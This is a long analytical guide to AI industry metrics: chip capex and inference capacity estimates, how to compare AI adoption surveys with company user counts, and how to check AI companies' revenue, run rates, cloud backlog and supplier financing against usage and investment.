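The four largest US spenders increased their capex 1.84-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. For computing to grow 2.5-fold, each dollar would have to buy 36% more of it than a year earlier (2.5 / 1.84 = 1.36), which is plausible. In Epoch AI's quarterly sales data, the chips sold in the third quarter of 2023 cost about $25,000 per H100-equivalent. Its later performance-per-dollar figures imply about $11,000 for the last quarter of 2025, a gain of about 1.4-fold a year. An older study of leading AI supercomputers, summarized by Epoch AI, gives a slightly lower gain of 1.25-fold a year, since their performance grew 2.5-fold a year while the cost of their hardware doubled.

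The match is limited evidence because the figures cover different buyers and periods. The 1.84-fold increase is one year's growth at four companies and includes spending on Amazon's warehouses. The 2.5-fold increase is a trend over more than two years for chips bought by everyone. TrendForce's nine companies increased their capex 2.06-fold in 2026, and using that number instead would lower the required gain to 21%. The estimates also aren't independent, because analysts derive most chip sales by dividing revenue by price, so their capacity figures already contain an assumption about performance per dollar. The check would catch a gross error, such as an estimate that capacity grew 5-fold on this spending, but it can't distinguish growth of 2.2-fold from 2.8-fold.

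### How many tokens the chips can serve

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Blackwell chips could generate if they did nothing else. It counted 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. It assumed they all ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

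A model answers a request in two stages that strain the hardware differently:

- **Reading the prompt.** The model processes all the input tokens at once and stores intermediate results for each of them in memory. This takes a great deal of calculation and little movement of data, so the chip's computing speed sets the limit.
- **Generating the answer.** The model writes one token at a time. For each one, the chips must fetch the whole model from memory, along with the stored results for that user's conversation. The calculation is small, so the speed of the memory sets the limit.

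Providers save time by serving many users together, because loading the model from memory once produces a token for each user. They can also process new prompts while data for other users' answers is being moved from memory. Suppose *B* users each send a GB200 rack an 8,000-token prompt and get a 1,000-token answer. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation, the rack needs 1.5*B* milliseconds for computing and 869 + 0.5*B* milliseconds for moving data. The two overlap, so the job takes as long as the slower of them.

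With 10 users, the rack spends nearly all its time fetching the model and generates about 11,000 tokens a second. With 100 users, it generates about 109,000. The two limits meet at 869 users and about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users beyond that only makes everyone wait longer.

Serving more requests at once can raise a system's total output but slow the service for each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of Nvidia's new Rubin system. When serving 1,536 requests at once, the system generated nearly 49,000 tokens a second, or about 32 for each user, and some users waited more than nine seconds for the first token. When serving five at once, it generated only 804 tokens a second, but 161 for each user. Epoch AI required at least 35 tokens a second per user, so the first result would narrowly miss that threshold.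 A capacity figure that doesn't specify the speed per user can be many times higher than what the system can deliver at a speed people find tolerable.

Real hardware falls short of its specifications, so Epoch AI calibrated the model against 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public benchmark. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The calibration cut the estimate for a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Most of the test runs used far less hardware than a full rack, so the worldwide estimate extrapolates well beyond the data.

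| Length of prompt | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips | Input and output together |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 65 billion |

Longer prompts reduce output because each user's stored results take up more memory and the model has to relate every token to more of the others. With a prompt 16 times as long, the same chips write one-fortieth as much text. The figure in the last column, which also counts the input tokens that go with each answer, falls by less than two-thirds. As agents with long prompts replace short chats, a provider's chips can write less text even while they are fully used and its published token count is still very large.

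### Supply and demand

Epoch AI compared this capacity with an outside estimate that all providers were processing a total of about 5 billion tokens a second. If that total includes input tokens, as Google's very likely does, it should be compared with the last column of the table, and the chips could serve between 13 and 36 times as many tokens. But Google said in July that it was supply constrained, and Anthropic had already cut its customers' quotas at peak hours.

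Several things could use up the apparent surplus. The leading closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5, and if half of that price was profit, as Epoch AI guesses, the model cost nearly four times as much to serve. If half the chips were also busy with training, the two effects together would shrink the 13-fold margin for long prompts to less than twofold, and peaks in daytime demand could use up the rest. However, the 60% of world capacity that isn't Blackwell would add to the surplus.

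Demand could also rise sharply if more people used AI as heavily as some engineers do. About 30 million people write software for a living, and 47% of developers in one survey used AI daily. All the daily users together would need about 200 million output tokens a second if they matched the average at Meta, or 4 billion if they each spent the $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some engineers. With 128,000-token prompts, the higher figure is eight times what the Blackwell chips could supply. The lower figure uses Meta's token count from the time of its leaderboard, so it probably overstates what the average engineer needs.

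Epoch AI expected capacity for a fixed model and prompt length to grow 3.4-fold a year, while its proxies for demand had been growing about 10-fold a year. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples every year, so a shortage would develop even if there were ample spare capacity at first. Epoch AI predicted that prices for the largest models would rise and that everyday users would move to smaller models, which are improving so quickly that those users might not notice the change.

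The 10-fold figure is the less reliable of the two. Google's total, one of the proxies, grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, and use by its outside developers grew about 4.6-fold in the year to that autumn. Some of the growth may have come from small models, which need far less computing per token. Epoch AI notes that better efficiency can reduce demand for large models, by making small ones good enough, or increase it, by making new uses affordable. Even at the lower rates, demand was growing more than 3.4-fold a year.

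### Capacity for agents

Later work suggests that the supply estimate is too low for agents. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on their memory and how fast they communicate with each other as well as on operations per second, with one GB300 as the unit. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) combined the index with chip sales and found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. The ratio of these figures implies that the average 8-bit operation had become about 1.8 times as useful for running agents.

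Tests of two Nvidia racks show how that can happen. Compared with the GB200 rack, the GB300 rack has up to 1.5 times the resources that matter for inference and costs 1.2 times as much to run, so on paper it should produce at most 1.25 times as many tokens per dollar. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured up to 2.31 times as many when the racks ran a large DeepSeek model. The newer rack's additional memory allowed it to divide up the work in a way that didn't fit on the older one. A small model that fits easily on both racks would presumably gain much less.

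Agents can also get most of their repeated input from a cache, but the May model treated every request as new. The estimate of 500 million output tokens a second is therefore probably too low for well-run agents. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a newer test that replays real coding sessions, including pauses, parallel agents and reuse of cached results.

Growth of 4.6-fold is about the same as the growth in Google's developer traffic. On these two figures, supply kept up with demand over the past year, although the first covers all the world's chips and the second only one company's customers. Anyone who uses the 3.4-fold or 4.6-fold rate in a forecast should say which workload it is for, because the older 3.4-fold rate may still be closer for ordinary chats with short prompts.

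### Training, experiments and inference

All these estimates describe what the chips could serve if they ran only inference. Developers also use the chips to train models and to test ideas in smaller experiments. The even split that Korinek and McKelvey used was only an assumption.

A developer can change its supply of tokens without any change in investment by moving chips between research and serving customers. Suppose it has the equivalent of a million H100s and uses 40% of them to serve customers. If it moves another 20% of them from research, it can process 50% more tokens without buying a chip. When it moves them back for a large training run, its token count may stall even though customers want more. A sudden change in one company's token total is therefore poor evidence of how much hardware it has installed.

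Evidence about who uses the chips is improving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five leading developers use for research, training and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts OpenAI's annual power figures from megawatts into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases resemble Nvidia's overall sales in each year. The result also depends on an allowance for the delay between sale and use.

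The best-known AI labs use only part of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million running worldwide, and that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's. Much of the world's capacity was therefore used for other work, such as ranking advertisements and posts or running other companies' models. A forecaster who assigned all the new chips to chatbots and agents would overestimate both the supply of tokens and the computing available to train the next models.

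The labs' own spending is growing faster than the capacity of new chips, so their share may be rising. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and estimates that OpenAI's is growing threefold a year. This spending covers training and experiments as well as inference, so its growth reflects existing demand only if most of the increase pays for serving customers. Otherwise, the company is spending ahead of demand.

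## How to compare adoption surveys and user counts

In the Census Bureau's survey for the two weeks ending November 1, 2026, 25% of US businesses said they had used AI. Gallup's figures for the third quarter show that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September.

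Other figures fall between these or well above them. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study by Gallup and two nonprofits in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of workers used AI at least monthly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) describes a survey of executives in which 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

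| Source | Whom it counts | What counts as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, Nov. 2026 | Businesses | Any use in the last two weeks | 25% |
| FRED Blog, Sept. 2026 | Businesses | Paying for AI | over 50% |
| Allen, Nov. 2025 | Firms, weighted by employees | An executive says the firm uses AI | 78% |
| Kemp, Q3 2026 | Employees | A few times a year or more | 53% |
| Lazer and colleagues, summer 2026 | Workers | Monthly or more | 45% |
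| Chalfant, Oct. 2026 | Employees | Weekly or more | 28% |
| Kemp, Q3 2026 | Employees | Daily | 16% |

Adoption surveys and user counts can give different figures and all be right, because they differ in whether they count firms or people, how often someone has to use AI to qualify, what period they cover, and how they describe AI.

### Firms and people

Most American firms are small, but most employees work for large ones, which use AI more. Allen gives the share of firms and of jobs in each size group. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated each group's adoption rate by averaging six Census surveys up to early October 2026.

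| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by share of firms gives an adoption rate of about 23%, while weighting it by share of jobs gives about 34% from the same answers.

Allen thinks the mix of firm sizes probably explains a considerable share of the gap between the Census figure and the executives' 78%. But in this calculation, weighting by jobs closes only 11 of the 55 points, even though the executives answered almost a year earlier. Firm size could explain more if adoption keeps rising with size inside the top group, where a company with 300 employees counts the same as one with 300,000. Other causes probably matter too. Executives may know more about their firm's AI use than whoever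 fills in the Census form, and they may feel pressure to say they use it.

A firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses AI, so the 78% is a poor measure of how many people use it. Allen treats the figure as an upper limit on access to AI tools at work, and recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses using AI and a survey of workers for the share of workers using it.

The figure that more than half of businesses pay for AI seems to come from Ramp, which handles business spending. If so, it describes Ramp's customers, who are probably keener on new software than the average business. Payment records are more reliable than people's memories, but they miss free use and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

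### How often and how recently

Someone who uses AI four times a year, at random times, has about a 15% chance of using it in any given two-week period. Gallup's broadest measure includes nearly all such people, while a question about the past two weeks would miss most of them.

The Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly survey of US workers, measures how often they use generative AI. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers used it for work, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week, and 12% had used it every day that week. Daily users were therefore 29% of all users, close to the 30% (16 ÷ 53) in Gallup's later figures, even though the two surveys' overall rates differ.

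Surveys can also produce different figures for the same frequency of use. One survey found that 35% used AI weekly in November 2025, but Chalfant reported 28% almost a year later. The 28% comes from a study that ran for two years, so it may include older answers, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of workers. A seven-point gap between two surveys is therefore not evidence of a trend, although a change of that size within one survey usually is if the question stayed the same.

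### What changed in the Census question

The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a sample of 1.2 million, and about 20,000 answer. It has asked about AI in three ways:

- From September 2023, it asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks.
- From November 2025, it asked about AI "in any of its business functions".
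- From October 19, 2026, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. An executive order had told federal agencies to use the new term.

Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) gives an adoption rate of 3.7% for the first survey in 2023 and about 10% for late 2025. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows the rate jumping to 17% with the first rewording of the question. The bank attributes the jump to firms that used AI in areas such as marketing and finance, which the old question left out.

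The rate then climbed from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running copy of the series. Someone who compared the first and last of these figures would conclude that adoption had grown 6.6-fold since 2023. To leave out the effect of the rewording, an analyst can calculate growth separately for each question and multiply:

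(10 ÷ 3.7) × (24.6 ÷ 17.3) = 2.7 × 1.42 = 3.8

Adoption grew about 3.8-fold if use in the rest of the business grew as fast as use in production before November 2025. Nobody can check that assumption, because the bureau did not ask about use outside production during that period.

The rewording also changed comparisons between industries. Allen calculates that measured adoption rose 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

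The second rewording seems to have mattered much less. Adoption fell from 24.6% to 24.2% in the first survey that used the new term, then rose to 25.0%. It had been rising by about 0.3 points per survey, so the first result was about 0.7 points below the trend, but the rate had fallen by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 with no change in wording. The bureau also replaced its examples of AI, which had included "machine learning" and "voice recognition", with ones that mention marketing, coding and customer service. The new examples may have reminded some businesses of ways they use AI, which could have offset any confusion caused by the new term.

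The new name may have confused some businesses. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that "do not know" answers rose to 13.9% after the change, from 10–11% in late 2025, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. The published rate of 25% includes these businesses in its denominator. If they used AI as often as the businesses that gave a definite answer, the rate would be about 29%.

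Survey estimates are noisier for small groups. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart in which AI use among firms with at least 250 employees appeared to fall from about 14% to 12%. These firms supply only about 2% of the answers, or about 440 per survey. Even after averaging six surveys, a two-point drop is close to what chance alone can produce. Under the broader question, AI use in the same group rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

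The level of the Census series may still be too low. In Europe, statisticians show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. On average, five times as many firms say yes as use AI in production. The St. Louis Fed applied the European pattern to the 7% of US firms that used AI in production in early 2025 and estimated that 34% used it for any purpose, twice the share that the reworded Census question found. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as the European survey does, makes little difference. The more likely cause is that a list helps people remember what they use. The Census Bureau also found higher rates when it asked more detailed questions in special supplements, including the one used in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

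### Company user counts

AI companies count active users, meaning accounts that used a product at least once in a given day, week or month. If a chatbot has 30 million users who use it every day, 30 million who use it once a week and 40 million who use it once a month, the company could truthfully announce 36 million daily users, 69 million weekly users or 100 million monthly users.

| Product | Active users | Period | Date of count |
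|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | over 900 million | Week | February 2026 |
| Gemini app | over 1 billion | Month | October 2026 |
| Google's AI Overviews | over 2.5 billion | Month | May 2026 |
| Meta AI | 1 billion | Month | May 2025 |
| Doubao | 100 million | Day | February 2026 |

Gemini's count is larger than ChatGPT's, but it covers a month rather than a week and was taken eight months later. A product's monthly count can't be smaller than its weekly count and is usually a good deal larger, so ChatGPT probably had more than a billion monthly users in February.

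User counts measure accounts, so someone with personal and work accounts may count twice, and a family that shares one account counts once. Many people also use several chatbots, so adding ChatGPT's users to Gemini's would not give the number of people who use AI.

The products differ in how much a person has to do to count as a user. A person opens ChatGPT on purpose, but anyone who types certain searches into Google becomes a user of AI Overviews. Meta put its assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which billions of people already used. When a company adds AI to an existing product, its user count can jump by hundreds of millions without anyone deciding to try AI. These counts measure how widely a company can distribute a feature. How often people come back and how many pay are better measures of demand, though most chatbot users don't pay.

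Microsoft has used anonymous device data to estimate the share of people who use any generative AI product, adjusting for differences between countries in internet access and in the devices people own. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, put the share for the second half of 2025 at 16.3% worldwide and 28.3% in the US, which ranked 24th.

Yet *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, based on a survey from the same half-year. Microsoft's data cover actual behavior but depend on the adjustments, while the survey depends on what people remember and what they consider to be AI. Because Microsoft measures all countries the same way, its figures are more useful for comparing countries than for estimating the share of Americans who use AI.

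### The comparison with computers and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming are also the source of the common claim that AI has spread faster than earlier technologies. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), they compared the adoption of AI, the personal computer and the internet, counting from the date of each one's first mass-market product: the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the IBM PC in 1981, and the internet's opening to commercial traffic in 1995. They took AI use from the Real-Time Population Survey and the older figures from government surveys.

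Three years after each technology's starting date, about 55% of working-age adults used generative AI, compared with roughly 30% for the internet and 20% for the PC. The difference was much smaller at work, where the researchers found that AI had spread about as fast as the PC.

The starting dates are debatable, but other reasonable choices don't obviously favor the older technologies. People could buy an Apple II in 1977, and starting there would make the PC look even slower. Cost is a better objection, since an IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, while a person can try ChatGPT free on a phone they already own. AI spread quickly partly because computers and the internet had already spread. Buying a family computer in 1984 also took far more commitment than asking a chatbot for a recipe, so equal adoption rates would not mean equal importance. The workplace result may be more informative,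 because employers have to fit either technology into the way people already work.

### What people do with it

Records kept by AI companies show what users do, which most adoption surveys don't cover. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) used software to classify about 1.1 million sampled conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. By July 2025, 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical advice, information or writing, and only about 4% of messages concerned programming.

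The study excludes ChatGPT's business plans and API use, so it understates the share of AI use that is for work. Software developers, who account for much of the token use, mostly work through other tools, so the 4% figure is far too low as an estimate of programming's share of all AI use.

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by occupational task. An edition from early 2026 found that in 49% of occupations, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, up from 36% a year earlier. But the later figure combines several samples and counts a task if it appeared in any of them, so it can rise but not fall as samples are added. A task also counts long before most people in the occupation use AI for it.

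Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by surveying workers about their own tasks. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the same name (2026), the share of workers who use AI is at least 20% in more than 80% of occupations and for more than 40% of tasks. It is at least half in 40% of occupations, but for less than 3% of tasks. Nearly every kind of job now has some AI users, but there are very few tasks that most people do with AI.

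### Breadth and intensity

Adoption rates measure the breadth of AI use (how many people use it) rather than its intensity (how much each person uses it). Breadth is limited because each person counts only once and some have no use for AI at work, but intensity has no obvious limit.

Suppose that 80 of every 100 workers could use AI in their jobs and that 40 already do. Each year, half of the remaining potential users start using it, and the average user doubles the number of tasks they give to AI.

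| Year | Users per 100 workers | Growth | Tasks per user per week | Total tasks per week | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | | 5 | 200 | |
| 1 | 60 | 1.5× | 10 | 600 | 3× |
| 2 | 70 | 1.17× | 20 | 1,400 | 2.3× |
| 3 | 75 | 1.07× | 40 | 3,000 | 2.1× |

In the third year the number of tasks more than doubles, but the adoption rate has nearly stopped rising, so journalists might well report that AI use has stalled. From then on, almost all the growth comes from existing users. If each task also takes more tokens, the token count grows even faster than the number of tasks.

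This pattern is beginning to appear in real figures. Between mid-2025 and the third quarter of 2026, the share of employees in Gallup's surveys who used AI at least a few times a year rose by about a third, from 40% to 53%, while the share who used it daily doubled from 8% to 16%. Requests per user of the Gemini app roughly tripled in the year to May 2026, based on the growth in users and requests described earlier. Daily use also has much more room to grow than occasional use, so it is the better measure to follow once most people have tried AI.

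Business adoption, at 25%, has more room to grow before it nears a ceiling, and it was still rising steadily in the autumn of 2026. But it reveals even less than surveys of workers do about how intensively AI is used, because a firm counts as one adopter whether it has one user or a thousand. The UK's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, in *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), avoids this problem by also asking firms what percentage of their staff use AI and how often.

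Much of the benefit goes to a few heavy users. In Lazer and colleagues' survey of 20,275 workers, 8% accounted for half of all the hours that respondents said AI saved them. If that group's savings doubled and nobody else's changed, the total would rise by half but the adoption rate would stay the same. The exact shares are uncertain because workers estimated their own savings, and the researchers weighted the online panel to match the population but didn't draw it at random. A very uneven distribution is plausible, though, since firms' spending on AI is also heavily concentrated, as the Ramp figures given earlier show.

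### Why adoption hasn't shown up in profits

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This share measures breadth, so it could stay the same while the effect grew at the companies that have one. The effects counted can also be losses as well as gains. Profit excludes some benefits, since competing firms that all cut costs with AI may pass the savings on to customers, and employees who finish early may keep the time for themselves.

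Still, other surveys have also found small effects on firms so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) were more positive about productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived.

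A common reply is that the benefits of a new technology arrive only after firms reorganize around it. Soto and colleagues write that technologies with many uses usually get better and cheaper first, then firms invest and adopt them, and only then do gains appear in productivity statistics. Electric motors are the standard example. Factories had them by the 1890s, but the large gains came in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings and workflows instead of just replacing the steam engine. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also expect gains later, though small ones. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years.

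The weakness of this reply is that it fits any absence of results, at least for a while. A simpler explanation is that executives in the same survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week, which is too little to expect much from, even after a delay. Comparing firms could help separate the two explanations. If light use is the problem, firms whose staff already use AI for many hours a week should be seeing gains now. If gains depend on reorganization, those firms should see little benefit until they also change how they divide up the work.

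## How to check usage and investment against revenue

A company can raise its token count by having its models reason for longer, and its capex by paying more for the same chips. Revenue is harder to inflate, because customers have to decide the product is worth the price. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Unrequested search summaries can't explain that growth, since nobody pays for them.

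Revenue can still understate use, because price cuts lower it even when customers use more. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. With the same usage but no price cuts or discounts, revenue would have grown by about 52% instead of 47%. Revenue can also overstate what users would pay, because some of it comes from advertisers. OpenAI's ads in ChatGPT bring in about $3 billion a year.

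### Gross and net revenue

In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. In October the figure turned out to be about $50 billion, although sales hadn't fallen. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, traces the higher figure to investor information that counted the full value of sales through partners, as Anthropic does.

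Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company, which keeps $20. Under gross reporting, the AI company records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net reporting, it records $80 of revenue, and the profit is the same. US accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic uses gross reporting, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. To compare OpenAI with Anthropic, an analyst can multiply OpenAI's revenue by about 1.4 (70 ÷ 50), as long as the proportion of partner sales stays the same.

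### Run rates and a year's revenue

Investors treat annualized revenue as the clearest signal of demand for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. Anthropic calculates its annualized revenue, or run rate, by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees. Because the company is growing so fast, this figure is far more than it has earned in any actual year.

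| Anthropic's revenue | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Last twelve months | October 2025 – September 2026 | about $35bn |
| Third quarter × 4 | July – September 2026 | $67.8bn |
| Run rate | October 2026 | $81bn |

The first row is based on figures from Sacra, a research firm, which reports that large customers paid $26.1 billion over those twelve months, or 74% of the total. Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even if it sold at October's rate throughout the fourth quarter, its revenue for the year would be about $53 billion, so a headline figure of $81 billion for 2026 revenue would be about 50% too high.

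A run rate based on 28 days can also jump because of one busy month. Ehsan calculates that Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October alone, and notes that the company warns in its filing of a slowdown, possibly a sharp one.

A run rate has the advantage of changing sooner than quarterly revenue. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, roughly 20% below the company's target, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). At that pace OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than the $10 billion it took in during the third, because much of the third quarter's growth came too late to count fully in that quarter's revenue. Someone who saw only the quarterly results would conclude that OpenAI was still growing quickly.

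### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same basis

Quarterly revenue gives the fairest comparison of growth. OpenAI's figures come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), and Anthropic's come from its stock market listing filings. OpenAI's first-quarter figure is calculated from its later growth.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | Growth | OpenAI | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
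| First | $4.7bn | | about $5.7bn | |
| Second | $11.6bn | 144% | $6.7bn | 18% |
| Third | $17.0bn | 47% | $10bn | almost 50% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues grew at nearly the same rate in the third quarter, but over a full year Anthropic's grew 12-fold and OpenAI's almost threefold. Counting partner sales in full would raise OpenAI's third-quarter revenue to about $14 billion, which closes more than half of the gap with Anthropic. On that basis, the run rates were about equal at the end of September, at $70 billion for OpenAI and $71 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic's run rate then rose in October, while OpenAI's stayed flat.

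Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year also rose, from about 950 to 11,900. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing one would noticeably reduce revenue.

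Losses need as much care as revenue because their size depends on what one counts. Anthropic's third-quarter result was a $2.5 billion profit excluding pay in shares and a charitable program, but a $567 million operating loss under standard accounting rules. A third figure, a $23.3 billion loss, includes $21.9 billion in accounting charges, mostly because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the same point about the first half of the year, when the company reported a loss of about $80 billion but had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

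OpenAI's losses are mostly real spending. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Revenue grew faster, so the loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Without the adjustments, the third-quarter loss was $13.5 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

### Cloud backlog

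A cloud company's backlog is contracted revenue that it hasn't yet earned. Backlog is stronger evidence of demand than a pledge, because a contract binds the customer. But the customer also has to be able to pay, and a few AI companies account for a very large share of the new contracts.

Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases by November 2026, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That included about $121 billion for Google's cloud, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists more than $100 billion for Amazon's. 박 reports that OpenAI has committed about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Some of this money will go to landlords and equipment makers, so the totals are larger than the two companies' share of cloud backlog.

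Both companies are counting on a lot of growth to meet these commitments. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its total by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year, which is more than its current run rate, even before payroll. OpenAI's commitments average nearly $190 billion a year if spread over four years, almost four times its run rate. It had over $130 billion in cash at the end of September, which would cover about eight months at that average.

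Contract terms give suppliers limited protection. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had $518 billion of computing contracts that it largely could not cancel. But if Anthropic couldn't pay, its suppliers would probably have to renegotiate. Backlog is therefore partly a forecast of the AI companies' revenue, and an analyst who cites both backlog and revenue as evidence of demand is counting the same customers twice.

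### When suppliers invest in their customers

In supplier financing, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in a customer that buys from it. Amazon's relationship with Anthropic shows how the same money can appear in several figures:

1. Amazon put about $13 billion into Anthropic, which counts as corporate investment.
2. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud, which looks like demand.
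3. Amazon built data centers to supply it, such as the one in New Carlisle, which count as capex.
4. Anthropic pays its cloud bill, partly with investors' money, and Amazon records revenue. Its cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39%, but Amazon doesn't say how much came from Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's value rose, and Amazon recorded a profit on its stake. Its second-quarter results include a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from Anthropic, which is more than its cloud business sold in a quarter.

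Amazon's investment in Anthropic equals at most 13% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, so most of that money must come from elsewhere. The useful measure is how much of an AI company's spending its customers pay for. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue covered 97% of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses. OpenAI's revenue covered about 48% of its costs, not counting the items excluded from its adjusted loss.

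OpenAI depended on investors even more in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, one of its largest investors. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was real, but it could not have been that large if OpenAI had stopped raising money.

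### Capex and cash flow

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for new investment. Epoch AI compared it with cash capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, operating cash flow grew about 23% a year and capex about 70%. If both trends continued, capex would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the five companies together would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their investment.

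Epoch AI's data end two quarters before the projected crossing, so they don't show whether it happened. Capex at the four largest spenders grew 84% in the year to the third quarter, faster than the trend, but that figure includes leases, which involve little cash at first. To check the projection, an analyst would subtract cash payments for property and equipment from operating cash flow, using the five companies' third-quarter filings. A small surplus wouldn't discredit the trend, since adjusting for seasonality delays the projected crossing by about a quarter.

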